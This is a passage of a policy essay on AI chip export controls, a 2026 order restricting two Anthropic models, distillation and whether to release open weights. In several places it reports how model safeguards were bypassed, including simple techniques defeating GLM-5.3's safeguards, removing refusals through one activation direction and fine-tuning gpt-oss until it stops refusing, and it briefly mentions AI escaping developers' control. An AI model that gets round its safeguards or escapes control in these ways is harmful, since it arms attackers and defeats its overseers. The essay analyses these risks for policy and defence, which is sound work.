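The smaller developer can catch up in any one row. If it put all its chips into the training run, it would match the larger developer's run, but it would have no chips left for experiments or customers during those 90 days. It can also wait for better methods to cut the compute needed for a given ability. A quarter of the compute would be enough after about nine months if the amount needed falls sixfold a year, or after about seven months if it falls tenfold.

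Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. By the same calculation, a gap of that size would put the Chinese developer 6.5 to 8.5 months behind, which is within the range that testers have measured. The match could be a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out distillation and differences in skill.

Losing experiments may hurt a developer more than one would expect from the number lost. If Josephson is right that the most valuable advances can be recognized only in large tests, a developer short of chips will fail to discover some of them and have to learn about them from others.

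A chip shortage in China hardly affects small users elsewhere. In this example, a criminal group could still run 50 agents on eight rented chips. Chip controls therefore limit the spread of a capability mainly by delaying the follower that will publish it.

### The chip rules and the evidence on smuggling

The first American controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and set quotas for the chips that some of them could buy. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. On the same day officials issued three documents against evasion, which warned companies about using Huawei's advanced chips and about letting Chinese models train or run on American chips, and advised them on how to protect their supply chains. According to ThinkSet, a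 magazine from a consulting firm, large data-centre deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates soon followed the decision to rescind the rule.

The worldwide quotas are gone. Sending Nvidia's most advanced chips to China is still illegal, but it happens anyway. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Huang had long denied this. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

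Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Huang told the senators he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard about the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also said that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the news. If the seller knows so little, officials who rely on sellers' records will struggle to enforce the rules.

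In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Better inspections would not solve this problem, because the chips never enter China and nobody has to smuggle them. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress when the law firm Mayer Brown reviewed the rules in June, would let the department regulate it.

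Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but its scale matters more. The 2,048 chips behind DeepSeek-V3 would fit in 256 ordinary eight-chip servers and amount to roughly 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Smuggling that many chips could give a follower enough to train a good model, but it would hardly change the balance between countries in research or in the number of agents they can run. It therefore takes much less smuggling to undermine efforts to limit the spread of capabilities than to undermine efforts to keep a rival behind.

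How long the controls can work will depend on China's ability to make its own chips. In *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) reports that China's newest immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are not yet ready for production. Chiu argues that American and allied companies speed up China's progress by continuing to service chipmaking equipment there, and that the United States could respond using its existing rules.

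### Capable models trained under the controls

In late 2022 some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China in AI. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), the lead shrank to months with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. (The article discloses that Alibaba owns its publisher, the *South China Morning Post*.) "Weeks" is probably too short, since Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days behind. But even a lead of several months is much shorter than three years, and nearly all of the narrowing happened while the export controls were in force.

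Chinese developers managed this partly by needing less compute. DeepSeek-V3 trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot use mixture-of-experts designs. By Epoch AI's rough figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with an eleventh of the compute. At the usual sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency, that would have taken about 16 months. Better engineering, distillation or an error in the speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute could explain the difference.

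A Lawfare article from June argues that denying chips to China may have sped up the loss of the American lead. A company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to use the ones it has more efficiently, and what it learns will still be useful when it gets more. Scarcity also makes open release more attractive. A developer that uses most of its chips for training has few left to serve customers, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own hardware.

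Both mechanisms are plausible, and both would make chip controls less effective at limiting spread. The idea that Chinese developers would be further behind if they had four times as many chips is less plausible, because American companies have plenty of chips and still try hard to use them efficiently. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the controls, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect.

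The best argument for chip controls is now that they limit how much AI China can deploy. Even if every Chinese model matched its American rival, America's roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute would let it run far more AI systems to do research, write software and defend it. This lead would last as long as China's chip shortage did.

The argument has limits. The controls restrict how many copies of AI models China runs much more than how many copies of Chinese models the world runs, because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries and anybody can run their open-weight models on American or European chips. A large deployment lead also doesn't protect against dangers that take only a few copies, such as a group getting help with one biological weapon.

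Two policy papers argue that the American government relies too much on chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It points to better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It suggests several layers of control, possibly including compute thresholds and limits on who can use hosted models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium and recommends focusing on monitoring and securing AI systems where people use them. That is good advice for capabilities that have already spread, but a weaker case against using chip controls to stay ahead, because a rival with fewer chips still can't run as many experiments or agents.

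### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use for hacking. The letter counted letting a foreigner use either model as a transfer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

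Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not tell at short notice which users were foreign. Nationality is much harder to check than location, since a Canadian in Chicago looks the same online as an American there. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account, and says the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.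 Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a method that bypassed them across a wide range of hacking tasks. But Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so officials had some reason to worry about future ones.

The government relaxed the order in stages:

- On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.
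- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

The order lasted eighteen days. Parekh says the models were off the market for twenty, so customers probably got them back a day or two after the order ended.

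*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. The timing gives this some support, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the letter, and nobody can switch that model off. But GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so people could not fully replace what the order took away. The order did little to keep China behind, because an interruption of less than three weeks hardly slows a developer that is already months behind. As a limit on spread, it closed one channel (hosted access to two models) and left all the others open.

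### Whether access is an export

The legal question is whether an AI company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But the foreigner must receive the technology, and Fable 5's users never see its weights or code.

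The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the department had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to restrict every foreigner in every country on that basis.

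Past practice mostly weighs against the Commerce Department already having the power to control remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A 2016 rule added that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that the department lacks this power, because Congress would hardly need to grant it otherwise.

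Distillation is probably the department's best argument, because it could make access amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn a model's answer into an export. It compares the answer to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that computers run. A skilled person can work backward from object code to something like the source, with difficulty, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code.

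Another theory is that export controls could apply to a model's answers instead of the model. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, export law can cover technical information whether a person or a machine produced it. If a model gave a foreigner controlled details about a missile part, that answer might need a licence. This seems a sounder basis for a rule, but it would cover only a few answers, and the June letter named the models themselves.

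Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving the question of authority unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about how far the government might go. They had reason to worry, because the same reading of the law could cover almost any American company that sells AI over the internet. If Congress wants officials to have this power, it would be better to grant it openly and define its limits.

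### What the order cost defenders abroad

Some of the people who lost access use strong models to find flaws in their own software. American infrastructure operators on the partner list waited two weeks for Mythos 5, while similar organizations in other countries waited until the whole order ended.

The harm depends on how much better the lost models were than the ones people used instead. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, suppose attackers find each flaw half the time. They succeed 40% of the time if the defenders' model finds 90% of flaws, and 80% of the time if the defenders use an older model that finds 70%. The harm would be large if the loss lasted. Losing the models for eighteen days mostly meant that people found and fixed flaws later, which harmed them only if an attacker found the flaw first.

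The loss of trust may last longer. A hospital in Toronto that builds its security around an American model now knows that it can lose access without warning and through no fault of its own. An open-weight model is less capable, but nobody can take it away. An order meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands therefore gives foreign users a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot control.

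### Weights that leave the developer

Export law applies more easily to a model's weights than to its answers, because the weights are the finished model and sending them to a foreigner plainly transfers the technology. The AI Diffusion Rule contained the most detailed controls on weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule barred anyone from exporting the weights of closed models above a compute threshold to the lowest tier of countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

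Those controls are not enforced today. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says the Trump administration rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown says only that the administration has a policy of not enforcing it. In a ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire said he found it interesting that the administration would not enforce the existing controls on models but had introduced new ones for Anthropic.

The rule never applied to open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open development outside the controls. A company could have broken the rule by sending its weights privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but not by publishing them for anyone to download. There is a case for the exemption, because American law generally protects the publication of information, but it is uncertain whether that protection covers billions of numbers that only a computer can use. Vagle (2026), in *A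 First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. This seems right for anything a developer needs before publication, such as chips or access to a stronger model to learn from. After publication, the remaining targets are mostly businesses, because large models need data-centre chips and many customers pay a hosting company to run the models.

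American officials considered measures against such businesses in the summer of 2026. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List of foreign organizations to which American companies can't export controlled goods without a licence. By September, according to Lawfare, there were proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

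Rules against hosting Chinese models would make them less useful to an American bank or start-up, and their developers might lose some business. A criminal who had already downloaded the weights would keep using them. Such rules might therefore help keep a rival behind, but they would do very little to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Beijing could limit spread more effectively, because it has authority over the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Uren reported that it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. It did not stop Moonshot, which released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. (Why followers publish their weights, and whether they will continue, is a separate question.)

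Some analysts are more concerned about whose models the world builds on. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead other countries to use Chinese models instead. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on an expensive closed one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026, CSIS) similarly warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Both may be right about influence and market share, but a country can lose customers to cheaper models and still have the most capable ones, so this isn't evidence against claim (b).

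### Distillation

Developers who allege distillation can see that a customer is asking questions systematically, but not what the customer does with the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract abilities from its models through distillation. In response to such allegations, some American officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The developers making these allegations have a commercial interest in the matter, but the allegations may still be true.

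The effect of stopping distillation depends on how much of followers' progress comes from it, which is unknown. The table shows how many months a follower's lag would grow in a year if the follower had been keeping pace with the leader and the leader then blocked some of the distillation.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from distillation | Leader blocks half of it | Leader blocks all of it |
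|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months |

The bottom row is probably too high, because in the earlier comparison of research speeds, all outside sources together, including distillation, accounted for a little under half of a Chinese developer's progress. If distillation's share is 10% to 25% and blocking partly succeeds, the lag would grow by about one month a year. That would be useful, but the leaders would need much more for a long slowdown.

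Leading developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for systematic questioning, limiting very heavy use, forbidding distillation in their contracts and warning one another about suspicious customers. They can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is often more useful for training than the final answer. Each of these measures burdens honest customers in some way, and heavy use is now normal because agents work on long tasks.

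Governments can add penalties through the Entity List or licences for access. Licences for named companies would be far easier to defend than the June order, which cut off allies and hospitals along with everyone else. Such licences would still miss a developer that buys access through a reseller, and they can't recover answers users have already posted online. Resellers may be the best place to start, since the NCSC found that they also supply attackers. Closing them down would make distillation harder and take the newest models away from some criminals.

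## Whether developers behind the frontier release their weights

Closing down resellers would make a leader's newest model harder to reach, but it would not affect capabilities that a follower has already published. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete, working attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI's separate assessment also rated GLM-5.3 highly at hacking. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview therefore achieves much less now than it did in April.

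In the split case, the release that gives everyone a dangerous capability will often come from a follower. Leaders sell access to their best models, so they have a commercial reason to keep the weights private whatever they think about safety. A follower has less to lose, and publishing brings it users and attention. As a capability gets cheaper to develop, more followers reach it, and each decides for itself whether to publish. If even one does, everyone has the capability, and nobody can reverse the release.

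### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this can go wrong even if every developer means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will do so only if they think it is good for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead.

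In their model, the action has a true value *V*\*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents sees *V*\* plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If *V*\* is negative and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, one agent acts wrongly with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). As with independent attackers, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

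If each of 5 developers has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance of at least one release is 41%. With 15 developers it is 79%. To bring the combined risk down to 10%, each of the 15 would have to reduce its own chance of error to 0.7%.

The curse is strongest for releases that do moderate harm. If developers' errors are normally distributed and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), there is a 93% chance that at least one of 15 developers will misjudge the release as beneficial. If the harm is twice as large, the chance falls to 29%, because errors that large are rarer.

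The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, that the action has the same value whoever takes it, that one agent is enough to carry it out, and that errors are independent. A developer that expects to gain customers from a release is probably more likely to misjudge it than the model assumes. Independence is also unrealistic, since developers read the same research and use many of the same tests. If all 15 always reached the same judgment, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%. If they did so half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 45%. But the 10% itself may be too low if everyone relies on one flawed test.

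Developers could escape the curse by deciding together. If five developers each had the same independent 10% chance of error and followed a majority vote, they would wrongly release a model less than 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Developers who can't consult one another can allow for the curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before they release a model when many others could do the same. National laws help only partly, because the government with the most favourable view of a release can still allow it.

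The three philosophers raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who defied their peers, and if Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to the other officials who could read the Pentagon Papers, he would probably never have leaked them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies suppressed independent action too much for other reasons. Ellsberg also risked prison, while a developer behind the frontier often profits from releasing its weights. The record of lone dissenters is therefore weak evidence about whether AI developers release too much.

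### Comparing a release with what is already available

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the added risk of releasing a model openly, compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. A developer that applies this standard strictly will publish even a dangerous model if similar ones are already available, because withholding it would prevent little harm.

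However, every release in a series can meet the standard even if their combined effect is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using the best open-weight model do $100 million of damage a year. A developer releases a model that would raise this by 8%, which is too little for most tests to detect. The next developer compares its model with that one, and its release adds another 8%. After ten such releases the damage is $216 million a year, although each developer could truthfully say its model was hardly more dangerous than the previous one.

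Actual steps have been larger. The best ExploitBench score for an open-weight model more than doubled between June and August, in two steps. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, scored 32%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Z.ai then reported 54% for GLM-5.3.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the gradual version a "boiling frog" effect. It also describes a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and many others follow because theirs no longer seem to matter. But those safeguards may still matter. Accidents such as bad medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, so each additional careless company adds to the harm.

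The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base scrutiny of a model on its distance from the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and models well below it would get lighter treatment. When capabilities spread but a few developers keep the lead, this is the wrong measure for dangers that depend on a model's absolute capability. A follower that stays well behind could qualify for lighter treatment indefinitely while its models became increasingly dangerous.

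Defenders of the marginal standard have two good replies. First, blocking a copy of something that anyone can already download deprives honest users of it and protects nobody. Second, the total risk need not grow, because better defences can keep the marginal risk low even as models improve, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. The first reply holds for exact copies but not for a model that is 8% better. The second depends on how fast defences improve, which is easier to be optimistic about in software than in biology.

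A more sensible rule would combine the comparison with a fixed limit. A developer could release any model that added little to what was already available, unless the model exceeded a certain level of danger. The AI company Thinking Machines comes close to this view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, where it calls the finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". Before releasing its model Inkling, the company also considered whether the model would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, but its conclusion rested mainly on the comparison with other open-weight models.

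### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used both a fixed limit and a comparison for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Developers usually test the version they plan to publish, but an attacker can train that version further. So for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

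They imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to use reinforcement learning, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

OpenAI trained the biology version with a web browser and specialized questions. Some questions required it to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory procedures. OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security contests, which are solved by breaking into a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's fixed limit was its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat.

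| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, which was below "High" | One point better on one test, worse on OpenAI's others | Worse on every test that either could do |
| Compared with open-weight models | Slightly better overall | Not compared |

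None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker can make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software at home, but making them on a live network would attract attention.

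OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. The study's design supports this conclusion better than an ordinary safety test would, because few attackers could train the model as well as OpenAI can. Still, the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so it may have missed some of the model's capabilities. It also gave the competing open-weight models no extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

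The comparison looks less reassuring when human experts are included. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of the experts' score. Other open-weight models did about as well, so the marginal risk was small, though the level was already high. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump.

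### What three Chinese developers did

Moonshot tried to reduce a dangerous ability, hacking, before publishing its model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that this ability rose steadily with further training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each flaw and succeeded if it could run arbitrary code on the target.

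| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 it had gained since Kimi K3, and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own measurements, Moonshot kept to that aim while publishing a model that solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its last one.

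Moonshot also defends the release by pointing out that closed models that were better at hacking had been publicly available for at least three months. That is a weaker justification than a comparison with other open-weight models, because criminals can't freely use a closed model.

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. It missed the announced release date and published the weights two weeks after the introduction, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The licence is more restrictive than the MIT licence, but that would do little to stop a criminal. Anthropic's team bypassed the safeguards easily, so the main benefit of the delay was probably that it gave defenders two weeks' notice.

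Alibaba, long one of the main publishers of open-weight models, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept its weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety may have been one reason to withhold the weights, but a company that believes it has nearly caught up also has more to gain by selling access. If other developers also withhold their weights as they approach the frontier, open-weight models will fall further behind even though those developers do not.

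If one developer behind the frontier withholds its weights, that only delays public access to a capability until another developer releases a comparable model. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3 private in July, GLM-5.3 would have made at least the same level of hacking ability public 32 days later. Withholding weights reduces risk more when few developers have a capability. In the simple model, where each developer has a 10% chance of error, persuading one of 15 developers never to publish lowers the chance of a wrong release only from 79% to 77%, while persuading one of three lowers it from 27% to 19%. China's draft export controls, which would ban exports of AI tools that generate malware, could affect several of these developers at once.

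### Removing knowledge and protecting safeguards

Thinking Machines summarizes research showing that users can remove a published model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so attackers have less to unlock.

Filtering training data looks more promising in biology than in hacking. Much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which conditions a procedure needs, and a model learns these from particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Thinking Machines cites, filtered out documents related to dangerous weapons. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful abilities and about as well on unrelated ones. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill. Moonshot removed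 the security material it had identified, and its model still solved 81% of the tasks.

Partial filtering may accomplish very little even in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training set, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained on the full amount. A model can presumably learn most facts from the half that remains. An attacker could also train the model on the missing documents or give it a web browser. OpenAI's earlier work found that browsing substantially improved results on biological-risk tests, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find online.

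Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive modification, for example by making a model hard to train towards certain tasks. Wallace and colleagues say future releases will probably need such methods, but did not rely on any of them to justify releasing gpt-oss. Hedlin wants the United States to develop and share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That seems worth trying, because a working method would help even with followers who have no interest in restraint, provided it didn't make their models noticeably worse.

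### The case for open release

The most familiar argument for releasing weights is that any company with servers can then offer the model, and competition among these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) therefore proposes giving American laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

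Open weights also let a hospital or law firm adapt a model to its work while keeping its records on its own computers. They give countries some independence from foreign suppliers, which has looked more valuable since the June order on Fable 5. But a downloaded model still reflects its developer's choices. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

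Releasing weights also helps researchers, who learned how shallow refusals are largely by examining the internals of published models. The arguments for open models collected in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) also include education and faster innovation.

As Moonshot argues, defenders can use an open-weight model to inspect old software that nobody would pay an expert to review. A team that fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities won the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest. GLM-5.3 may suit defenders unusually well, because they mainly need to find flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, it is slightly better than Fable 5 at finding them but still worse at exploiting them.

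*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* adds that publishing the weights of a model like Mythos doesn't let everyone use it, because a user also needs suitable tools and a lot of computing power. GLM-5.3, for example, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, though a criminal group could rent the hardware.

These are strong reasons to have good open-weight models, but few of them require a model that is skilled in virology or hacking. A model that adds no risk because a similar one is already available probably also adds few of these benefits, unless it is cheaper, comes from a more trusted country or is better at harmless work. Moonshot could reasonably claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at harmless work.

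Security researchers are the main exception, since they need the dangerous skills themselves. Thinking Machines proposes staged release for them. A developer first gives vetted defenders hosted access, then lets them fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and publishes the weights only if the evidence at each stage supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. Both let the developer stop if it discovers a danger. But the developer has to move through the stages quickly, because another follower may publish a similar model before the defenders have finished their work.

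## Preparing defences before capabilities spread

Staged release gives chosen defenders a head start over the public. The gap between the leading developers and the rest gives everyone a longer head start, because people can see what frontier models do some months before criminals can download the same ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

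### Toner's argument

Toner is answering a case for nonproliferation that has five steps:

1. AI is advancing quickly, including in coding and scientific research.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon.
3. There are enough malicious people in the world that somebody will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop such attacks today, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
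5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore to stop such models from spreading.

She accepts the first four steps and rejects the fifth. Her main example of the fifth step is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into the models people can use.

Toner objects that any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time, so enforcing a policy to keep one capability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, means monitoring more people every year. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Strict nonproliferation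 for AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner goes further than many supporters of open models. Because the attacks would still be possible, she concludes that governments and companies should use the buffer to make society less vulnerable to them. Much of the work she lists can be done without AI, including teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

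Delaying the release of open-weight models lengthens a buffer by making it end later, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, because people can begin preparing once they know that a capability is coming. For instance, AI companies already run trials to find out how much their models help people make biological weapons.

Toner wrote that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Testers have since measured shorter lags of two to ten months for open-weight models in general and about a year for models that run at home. She accepts that a buffer might be too short to prevent huge damage. She also cautions that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. That would be harder to plan for, because there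 would be no buffer at all. The attack frameworks of autumn 2026 may be a mild example, since they made existing open-weight models more useful to criminals.

The argument covers only misuse. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI that escapes its developers' control. Harm that begins at a leading developer, as the July attack on Hugging Face did, can occur before followers have the capability and before anyone outside the company knows about it.

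### Avoid, defend, remedy

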